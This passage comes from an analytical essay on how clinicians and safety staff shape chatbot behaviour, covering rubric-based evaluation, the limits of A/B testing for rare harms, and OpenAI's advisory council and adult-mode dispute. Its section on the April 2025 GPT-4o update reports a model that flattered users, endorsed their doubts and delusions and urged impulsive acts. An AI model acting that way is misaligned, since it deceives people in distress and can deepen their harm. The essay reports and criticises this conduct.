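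The raters account for some of the difference. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. They trained together and received feedback on their agreement after every 30 conversations. The rubric also differed. Clinicians using it check, for instance, whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when one was needed. They can agree on that far more easily than on whether a reply deserves a 3 or a 4 for empathy. The worst fault also determines the rating on each of the rubric's five dimensions, so a chatbot can't make up for one dangerous sentence with several good ones.

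High agreement of this kind does not prove that clinicians share a view of good care. Once a rubric requires a direct question about suicide, a psychiatrist who would have waited to ask can still confirm that the chatbot failed to ask. The people who wrote the rubric had already decided that the chatbot should ask, in this case with the help of clinical guidelines and months of public comment. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tested chatbots in conversations with distressed teenagers, describes the same kind of disagreement during the preparation of its rubric. Two training sessions helped the clinicians apply the rubric, but they struggled to agree on the right balance between different approaches to safety. The paper concludes that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective.

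A model judge may agree with clinicians more than they agree with one another. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbots' replies were. The correlation was 0.41 between two clinicians and 0.49 between a clinician and the model judge. One possible reason is that each clinician has rating habits the others don't share, while the judge's ratings stay closer to the middle. If so, the judge is a good substitute for a typical rater, but it may be a poor substitute for the one rater who notices a danger the others missed.

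### The case for rubrics

Developers have strong reasons to accept these losses, starting with the number of conversations. No panel of psychiatrists could read what half a million people with possible signs of psychosis or mania write to ChatGPT each week. A rubric lets a few hundred clinicians influence replies they will never see, and developers can reuse it for each new model. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June 2026 physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and that the company was turning their feedback into rubrics.

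That comes to about 2,700 replies each if spread evenly over a network of about 260 physicians, which is a lot of repetitive work. But OpenAI has also used experts in other ways. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into a later one. Specialists in suicide prevention and forensic psychology advised on when the system should write one, how much earlier conversation was relevant, and how long the model should consider it. This advice draws on knowledge of how danger develops over time, which experts have little chance to use when grading single replies. OpenAI reports that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but gives no starting rate.

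Rubric scores have risen quickly. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 32% on HealthBench and GPT-5, when allowed to reason at length, scored 67%. Scores naturally rise when a company trains models to do well on a rubric, so ratings by clinicians who read the replies are more convincing. In the comparison OpenAI published in June 2026, a panel of physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to those that other physicians had written with unlimited time, and found that the model less often missed a warning sign or a need for referral. OpenAI organised the comparison and chose the conversations, but the results, together with the clinicians' ratings from October 2025, are still fair evidence that the work with physicians was accompanied by better replies as well as higher scores.

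Outsiders can also inspect a published rubric, which they can't do with a psychiatrist's private judgement. A doctor who thinks a criterion is wrong can point to it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The paper could then remove every criterion about seeking medical care and recalculate the scores to see how much they depended on that advice. Outsiders can't inspect most of the clinicians' work for the October 2025 update, because OpenAI keeps the resulting tests for internal use.

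A score can also depend on who or what applies the criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) graded one of OpenAI's models on HealthBench using a different judge model from OpenAI's. The score was 6.4 points below OpenAI's published figure on the criteria that physicians had agreed to apply across many conversations, but the new judge was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation. The paper avoids comparing its scores with published ones. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older assessment research in which vague criteria led human raters to interpret a rubric inconsistently or fall back on general impressions.

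A model judge also needs good instructions from experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the written guidelines that specialists in finance, law and biomedicine had used to label documents. With plain instructions, four models, now well out of date, matched the specialists' labels only 64% to 69% of the time on average. Bentley and colleagues used one of the four, GPT-4o, as one of their judges, and their results were stable across judges. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but an older model may do well as a judge when clinicians have broken the question down for it.

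Even a well-made rubric can mislead a team that looks only at the average score. *Cura 1T* describes a round of training meant to stop a model leaving out points that HealthBench's rubrics required. The model's score on HealthBench Professional rose from 50% to 60%, but it fell by 25 percentage points on the conversations where the model had got worse. On a harder set of conversations from the original HealthBench, the score on those that had got worse fell by 51 points. The developers undid that round of training, cleaned the examples and tried again, eventually reaching 66% on HealthBench Professional. They could do this because they had checked individual groups of conversations and were willing to give up a higher score.

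## Why warnings from specialists inside a company lose to product metrics

A psychiatrist or teacher who works inside an AI company has some advantages over one who grades replies from outside. She can try a model before its launch and take a concern straight to the decision-makers. But they also see figures on how many users like the new model and how often those users come back, and she seldom has figures of her own to support her concern.

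### Posts and powers

In 2025 OpenAI hired a full-time psychiatrist with a background in forensic psychiatry to help research how its products affect users' mental health (Landymore, *OpenAI Says It's Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist*). OpenAI's statement did not say who the psychiatrist would report to or whether they could delay a release, and Landymore found it unclear whether anyone would act on the psychiatrist's advice. A researcher can find that a model harms people and still have no say in whether the company releases it.

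Other staff have influenced ChatGPT's behavior more directly. The Model Behavior team is responsible for its tone. Andrea Vallone, who led the model policy safety team until announcing her departure in November 2025, played a key role in shaping ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI seeks new safety chief amid lawsuits and staff exits*. OpenAI describes the people who try out each new model by hand as experienced model designers, so their expertise is in chatbots rather than in psychiatry or teaching. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board formally oversees safety across the company.

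Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved the rules that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. Giving specialists a formal say evidently doesn't guarantee that they will object, or that their objections will succeed.

OpenAI is comparatively easy to study because it has explained one of its own mistakes at length and many of its staff have talked to reporters. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. What happened at OpenAI may not be typical of Anthropic, Google or Character.AI.

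### A month with 981 ChatGPT users

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new voice for ChatGPT that sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious that the company cut the sound. Outside testers thanked the chatbot more often when it used this voice, and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so a group of its safety researchers joined a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that specialised in how people interact with computers. In autumn 2024 they analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. To their surprise, ChatGPT's voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussions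 of whether AI is conscious.

The researchers published these findings in March 2025. The study produced the idea of encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. But the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for this, and three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. ChatGPT had break reminders by 2 September, when OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).

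The doubters were right that a link between heavy use and poor outcomes doesn't show that the use caused the harm, since lonely or troubled people may talk to a chatbot more. The study was also far too small to reveal the rarest problems. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group of 981 would include, on average, fewer than one such person.

But a reminder to take a break needs much less proof than, say, a daily limit. It costs little, users can ignore it, and the company can remove it if it doesn't help. OpenAI could also have tested the reminder by showing it to half of a group of heavy users. Clinicians reason similarly when they manage a possible delirium first.

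Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that anyone formally rejected the reminder, or that anyone rejected it to protect usage figures. The researchers had a finding and a suggestion, but the feature belonged to the product team. The researchers had to judge how much of their colleagues' goodwill to risk by pressing for the reminder.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In early 2023 OpenAI paid an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial, because researchers had judged their work by whether it impressed people and did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly was an important measure of success, and Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

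OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. In training, the company rewards a model for replies that do well on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. This time it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

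Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. The users preferred the replies of a version known inside the company as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

Before a release, OpenAI staff also talk to the new model themselves, which the company calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH seemed off to the team because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and chose to launch because users in the A/B test had liked the model.

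OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day, and it later said the launch had been "the wrong call".

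The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem internally but nobody recorded it as a reason to stop the launch.

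A tester would have had trouble recording it anyway. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users and replies on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI's written policy discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's testers had an impression they couldn't fully explain, much like the allocator at Weave who called his judgement a feeling. In a meeting where everyone else has numbers, "It feels slightly off" is easier to set aside than "It will tell a man that his neighbours really are sending him messages", which someone could have checked that afternoon.

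The testers were right this time, but one case is little evidence of how reliable such impressions are. The episode is well known because the model failed in public. To judge the decision fairly, we would also need to know how many earlier updates felt slightly off to someone and turned out to be fine, and OpenAI's account doesn't give that number. If testers complain about every change of tone, a manager who overrules them will usually be right.

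OpenAI promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat problems such as deception or an unreliable personality as grounds for blocking one. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These promises address the reasons the warning failed, but OpenAI did not say who would give the approval or whether a tester could insist on a delay. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better guide, but someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

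The model that OpenAI restored had problems too. OpenAI said this version gave more balanced replies, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. It remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which agreed with users less readily and pushed back on delusions.

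Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is probably true for most users, but the figure also includes people who come back every night because the chatbot agrees with them.

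### Why rare harms don't show up in an A/B test

Suppose a company gives 100,000 people the old version of a chatbot and another 100,000 the new one. With the old version, 0.07% of people show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That rate is OpenAI's, and the other numbers are invented for illustration. The new version makes these signs 20% more common and raises the share of people who come back the next day by half a percentage point.

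| Measure | Old version | New version | Probability of a difference at least this large by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who come back | 50,000 | 50,500 | about 2.5% |
| People with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 70 | 84 | about 26% |

Analysts usually accept a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The rise in return visits meets this standard, but the rise in psychosis or mania does not.

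The reason is that small counts vary a lot by chance. When an event is rare, the typical random difference between two groups is roughly the square root of the two counts added together:

√(70 + 84) ≈ 12

The actual difference is 14, barely larger than the typical random difference. For return visits, the typical random difference is about 224 and the actual difference is 500. The test can therefore detect a 1% increase in visits (from 50,000 to 50,500) but miss a 20% increase in psychosis or mania. With groups of this size, the second count of psychosis or mania would have to reach about 96 before an analyst accepted the increase as real.

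A missed 20% increase would add 112,000 people to the roughly 560,000 ChatGPT users who show such signs each week.

Real tests are likely to do worse than this example. If the detection software wrongly flagged 70 healthy people in each group, the counts would be 140 and 154, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Some harms also take weeks to develop, and a short test would end before they appeared. Tests also miss harms that the company doesn't measure. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it would have had no data for the second row of the table.

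The figures in the second row are compatible with anything from a 13% fall in cases to a 65% rise, but a company that launches unless someone proves harm will mistakenly treat them as reassuring. A psychiatrist who objects has to prove a rise that the test was too small to detect, while the product manager only has to show that people came back.

Reversing the burden of proof would block almost every release, including an update like GPT-5 that makes the chatbot safer, because the company would have to rule out any increase in a rare harm. Larger tests would help. With about 620,000 people in each group, the company would have a four in five chance of detecting the 20% rise. ChatGPT has more than enough users for that, but a larger test also exposes more people to a model that may hurt them.

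A better option is for experts to name a common behavior that tends to lead to the rare harm. A psychiatrist could suggest counting how often each version agrees with a delusion in staged conversations. If the old version does so in 10% of them and the new one in 20%, comparing 500 conversations per version will nearly always reveal the difference before any real user is at risk. The company would still have to take the psychiatrist's word that agreeing with delusions harms people, but that claim is much easier to accept than a feeling because it appears in clinical guidelines.

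### Staff who raised concerns before ChatGPT

Researchers found similar problems in technology companies before chatbots became popular. They interviewed staff who mostly worked on AI fairness and other ethical questions rather than clinical safety. These staff also had to persuade product teams to accept delay or expense for a benefit that was hard to measure.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people in 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. Eleven of them did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most said they lacked measures that captured the value of their work, and some had to express it in clicks or new customers. Organisations usually acted only under outside pressure, particularly from the press. Some staff used this by asking in meetings what would happen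 if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked mainly on AI ethics. Their colleagues were generally friendly and said they wanted to help, but had launch dates to meet. A former engineer and ethics worker said that "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when an ethical problem might delay someone's product. Many said their success depended on diplomacy. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with engineers when she could, and offered instead to help them make a better product.

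An intern whom the researchers call James had a task much like arguing for the break reminder. His company made its money from people's attention, and he had to work out whether it should slow down its AI products to make them more responsible. To persuade anyone, he needed proof that the company would lose more money by leaving the products alone than by slowing them down. He didn't think he had seen any while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months, so he couldn't easily learn what others had already tried.

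Raising a concern could be personally risky. Dave, who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a product just before launch, with nothing to protect him if they objected. He thought people in that position were often too junior to make such decisions. Several interviewees believed the risk was greater for women and people from ethnic minorities. A few described a better arrangement, in which every project was assessed at the start and sensitive ones went to a committee for approval.

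These studies probably overstate the problem in some ways and understate it in others. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues approached refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew whether their companies had an AI ethics team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. That is too few to generalise from, but the result would be odd if the teams were influencing launches.

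OpenAI's history partly fits this pattern. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested the company's language model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others also worried about Replika, an app that used the model to provide artificial friends. Staff debated the issue, and some thought adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika then stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The concern about Replika prevailed when OpenAI had no chatbot of its own, and so no chatbot users to lose, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't establish how much the concern contributed to the split.

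Specialists' concerns have also prevailed since then. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing for vulnerable users, and many of them thanked him or offered to help. GPT-5 followed in August, and the update that clinicians had worked on followed in October. Psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. But by then executives had received strange emails from users, an update had failed in public, and the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, were preparing or pursuing a lawsuit. It is hard to separate the effect of the specialists' arguments from that of the outside pressure.

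### Resignations and replies since 2025

In October 2026 David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its framework for handling severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he objects to OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He thinks this is too dangerous for systems as powerful as the newest ones, and wants safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power.

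Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he called his colleagues smart and hard-working and wrote that they try to make good choices. According to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, he also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing reactor meltdowns or stopping financial systems from collapsing. The site's tone is sensational, but the remark is consistent with the argument Reuters describes. If it is accurate, OpenAI was short of people who know how other industries prevent accidents, which is also a kind of domain safety knowledge.

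Robinson was writing mainly about catastrophic failures, not about chatbots that flatter people in distress. He is also only one former employee, and people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. But few people have probably seen as many of the company's launches from the safety side, and he describes the same rush as Ali and colleagues' interviewees. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

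Two researchers who resigned in February 2026 also raised the difficulty of keeping to stated principles. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI over its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig feared that the advertising business would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote in a letter on leaving that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he did not say why he was leaving, so his letter is weak evidence about any particular decision.

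The reorganisation that cost James his bosses has continued. In August 2026 Chloé Bakalar, who led OpenAI's work on ethics, left the company, as The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). The same month, OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. Heidecke has left too, and WIRED reports that Mia Glaese now leads both research and safety.

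OpenAI presents the last of these changes as an improvement. In a statement to WIRED, an executive named Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. That would address a common complaint from Ali and colleagues' interviewees, that teams consulted them only when a product was nearly finished. A single leader can also settle disputes between safety and research quickly. But a specialist who wants to delay a model must now convince a leader who is also responsible for research progress and for getting the model built.

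## What advisory councils can and cannot decide

Companies that want outside advice often set up advisory councils. Council members have no launch date to meet, and a professor whose advice the company ignores still has her university job, so they should find it easier than employees do to tell the company it is making a mistake. But they visit only occasionally, see what the staff choose to show them, and may hear about a decision after the company has made it.

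Advisory councils differ a lot in how much they can do to get domain safety knowledge to AI development teams. One might read internal test results and publish its opinion of them, while another listens to a presentation twice a year. Companies call both advisory, so the label gives little indication of a council's powers.

### The parts of a council's power

A council's power depends on several things, most of which outsiders can check. One is who controls its membership. A company that chooses, pays and can dismiss the members can pick people who are likely to agree with it, and close the council if they don't. Fixed terms, or an outside body that fills vacancies, would give members some protection.

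Council members also need enough evidence to form their own opinion. A psychiatrist who watches a chatbot respond well to one frightened man can't tell how often it agrees with such men that their neighbours are sending them messages. She would need test results or transcripts to find out, and the right to ask for material that the company didn't think to bring.

A council, like a single expert, can still advise against building a product if the company consults it before announcing the product.

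A council that can publish its advice has some influence even over a company that dislikes the advice, because customers, journalists and regulators can read it. Confidentiality agreements usually determine whether members can publish, and companies rarely release these agreements. But if a council has existed for two years and none of its advice is public, it probably can't publish.

The company may also have a duty to answer the council, ideally in writing, stating which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected the others. Without an answer, members may never learn whether their advice changed anything. They will also find it hard to make their next recommendation more useful if they don't know why the company rejected the last one.

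The last part is the right to decide on releases. None of the councils described below had this right, and bodies with binding powers work so differently that they need a separate discussion.

An advisory council's powers can partly make up for one another. A council that can publish can make a release embarrassing even if it can't stop it. But a veto is of little use to members who never see the test results, because they don't know when to use it.

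### OpenAI's council on paper

OpenAI announced its council on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*. The company had consulted many of the members informally earlier that year and had held the council's first meeting the week before the announcement. The members were to advise the company, ask it questions and help it define healthy use of AI.

Most of the eight founding members studied how technology affects people's minds. David Bickham studies young people and social media at Boston Children's Hospital, and Mathilde Cerioli studies AI and child development at the nonprofit everyone.AI. Munmun De Choudhury, at Georgia Tech, uses computational methods to study mental health online. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary designs digital games for mental health, and David Mohr studies how technology can help treat depression and anxiety. Andrew Przybylski researches video games and social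 media at Oxford. Sara Johansen, a psychiatrist, founded a digital mental health clinic at Stanford. Robert Ross, who began as a paediatrician, used to run a large health foundation in California.

OpenAI didn't describe any of the eight council members as a specialist in suicide prevention, although Adam Raine's parents were already suing the company over his death. Some members knew a great deal about depression, and OpenAI said it was also working with crisis intervention clinicians through its physician network. But those clinicians mainly advised on model behaviour and graded replies, while a council member could question a whole product, so the gap on the council still mattered.

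By June 2026 the same page, still dated October 2025, named only six members. Johansen and Przybylski were gone, along with the description of the council as "eight-person". Johansen now works for OpenAI. In its announcement of a partnership with the American Psychological Association, the company calls her its head of mental health and well-being product policy. That probably explains her removal, since an employee can't also be an outside adviser, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Przybylski's absence remains unexplained. OpenAI doesn't describe any of the remaining six as a psychiatrist.

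Johansen's move may have increased her influence, since as an embedded expert she can presumably see products months before a council member would hear about them. But she has given up the independence that made her useful as an outsider, and if she disagrees with a launch, she now faces the same difficulties as specialists at other AI companies.

In the council's founding text, OpenAI promised it little power. OpenAI chose the members. It promised "regular check-ins" and recurring meetings on topics such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations, but didn't commit to showing the council any particular data or to consulting it before a launch. It didn't mention pay, terms of office, a right to publish or a duty to reply. It also wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had similarly said that the council would advise on product, research and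 policy decisions but that the company "remains accountable" for its choices.

The members may have agreed on better terms in private. If so, outsiders can't check those terms, and members who were ignored couldn't point to a public promise the company had broken.

### Advice that OpenAI took

OpenAI's best example of the council's influence comes from before the council existed. While developing parental controls for ChatGPT, the company asked individual experts who later joined the council which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. According to OpenAI, their feedback shaped the tone of the messages to feel caring and respectful to both the teenager and the family.

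The tone of a message to parents matters because a parent who receives an alarming one at midnight might burst into the child's room and start shouting, and a teenager who expects this may stop confiding in anyone. Psychologists who work with families know how such a conversation can go wrong. OpenAI also consulted experts while it was still deciding what to build, which is early for a technology project. However, the only account of what the experts changed comes from OpenAI, and it doesn't include any advice that the company turned down.

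A similar feature for adults followed. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it was working closely with the council and its physician network on a way for users to name someone who could be told if they needed support. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature, which the company began releasing in May. If automated monitoring detects that a user may be planning self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they think the danger is serious, the contact receives a short notice that leaves out what the user wrote.

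Several outside groups helped with this feature, including the American Psychological Association, so it's impossible to tell which parts came from the council. De Choudhury praised it in the launch announcement as "a step forward to human empowerment". She may well be right, but OpenAI decides which of its advisers' opinions appear in its announcements, and it would not have quoted an adviser who thought the feature was a mistake.

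In both cases OpenAI had already decided to build a safeguard, and the experts helped it build a better one. Neither case shows what happens when the council wants OpenAI to give up a product.

### The adult-mode dispute

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. According to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, Altman hadn't told his employees in advance, and the timing caused frustration inside the company. It's unclear from the reports whether anyone had told the council, which had met OpenAI's staff only the week before, but if employees didn't know, the council probably didn't either.

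Altman argued for the decision on grounds of freedom. He said OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT because of worries about mental health and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" and "treat adult users like adults". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reports that he defended the decision within two days, after heavy criticism. According to the Journal, he had also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

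OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. When it briefed the council on its progress in January, all eight members objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that children would find ways to reach it. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". People who spoke to the Journal described the members as "unanimous—and furious", according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

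The Decoder at one point calls this a unanimous vote, but more detailed summaries describe members objecting in a briefing, so there may not have been a formal vote. The summaries also don't make clear whether members had raised their concerns before that meeting. They agree that OpenAI told the council it intended to go ahead anyway. The chief executive had announced the plan three months before the briefing, so changing course would have meant a public retreat.

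The objection about children depended partly on how well OpenAI could tell a user's age. Its system guesses age from how a person uses ChatGPT, and at one point it classified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would treat about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

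The estimate that twelve million teenagers would have seen erotica is probably too high, because most might not have asked for it and the company may have planned a further check. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026) reports that users would probably have had to verify that they were over 18. But even an error rate of 1% would let a million teenagers through. The council and the company seem to have agreed that some children would get access. They disagreed about whether that was acceptable, and a better age detector would have reduced the disagreement but not ended it.

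Better age detection would not have addressed the other objection, because an adult who proves his age can still become dependent on a chatbot that flirts with him. OpenAI planned to limit the feature to text, with no erotic images, voice or video, but the reports don't connect this limit with the council. The users in the cases the council member mentioned had become attached to a chatbot that OpenAI didn't allow to write erotica.

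Some employees shared the council's concerns, warning of compulsive use, users moving towards more extreme material, and chats replacing real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, a critic of the plan, led product policy until leaving OpenAI early in 2026. The circumstances of the departure are disputed, so it is poor evidence of how OpenAI responds to criticism, though TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax* treats it as a warning sign.

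At the start of March OpenAI postponed the feature again, this time without a date. It said it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", and that adult mode was still coming. The Journal's account of the January meeting came out soon afterwards. In the last week of March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely. The company confirmed this and said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) adds that OpenAI thought there was not yet enough "empirical evidence".

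The project was still on hold in September 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reports that it had no launch date and the existing restrictions on erotica still applied. Meanwhile, OpenAI had become stricter with younger users. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version, announced in August, that is barred from using romantic language or terms of endearment. OpenAI also instructs it more strongly not to suggest that it has feelings, to reduce emotional dependence. These rules fit what the council had said about children and attachment, though Axios doesn't attribute them to the council.

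### How much the council contributed to the hold

Several other groups and problems were also pushing OpenAI toward this decision, so it may not have been a response to the council's eight experts alone. The experts did object first, and OpenAI's stated reason matches one of the council's two main concerns, emotional attachment.

Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that this may have been the decisive objection. The outlet's interpretation is plausible because OpenAI was preparing to go public and had just listed the lawsuits over users' deaths, of which there were at least eight, among the main risks to its business.

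OpenAI employees questioned whether an erotic chatbot suited a company whose stated mission is to benefit humanity. A former senior employee said the issue was one reason he left, and told the Financial Times, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". His concern was much the same as the council's, so OpenAI could have decided to study emotional attachment without outside advice.

OpenAI's engineers had trouble too. The models had been trained to avoid sexual content, and getting them to write it reliably was harder than expected. When the engineers used training data that contained sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

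OpenAI was also cutting products it considered distractions. In the same week, it announced the end of Sora, its video generator, which used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue. None of the reports mentions the council objecting to Sora. If OpenAI dropped one side project for business reasons, it could have dropped another for the same reasons a few days later.

News organisations differ on whether they include the council in explaining the hold. Sriram, reporting for Reuters, attributes the hold to a focus on core products and mentions the concerns of employees and investors. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, also mentions staff and investors but not the council. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* lists the advisers first in its headline, but its evidence about them comes from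 the Journal's earlier story about January. None of these accounts quotes an OpenAI executive giving the council's objection as a reason for the hold.

The best evidence is that OpenAI kept working on the feature after the January meeting, even though the council had objected as strongly as it could. At the start of March, the company was still promising to release it. The objection alone was clearly not enough to stop the feature. The other pressures, which included money, a possible share sale and a model that kept producing illegal scenes, might well have been enough without it.

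The council may still have had an indirect effect. After the Journal published the phrase "sexy suicide coach", any investor worried about OpenAI's reputation had a vivid example of what critics would say after the next death. Employees who opposed the feature could point to eight outside experts who agreed with them. This is a guess about how people reacted, but if it's right, the council's advice had more influence after someone leaked it than when the members gave it in private. The published terms gave members no right to make it public themselves.

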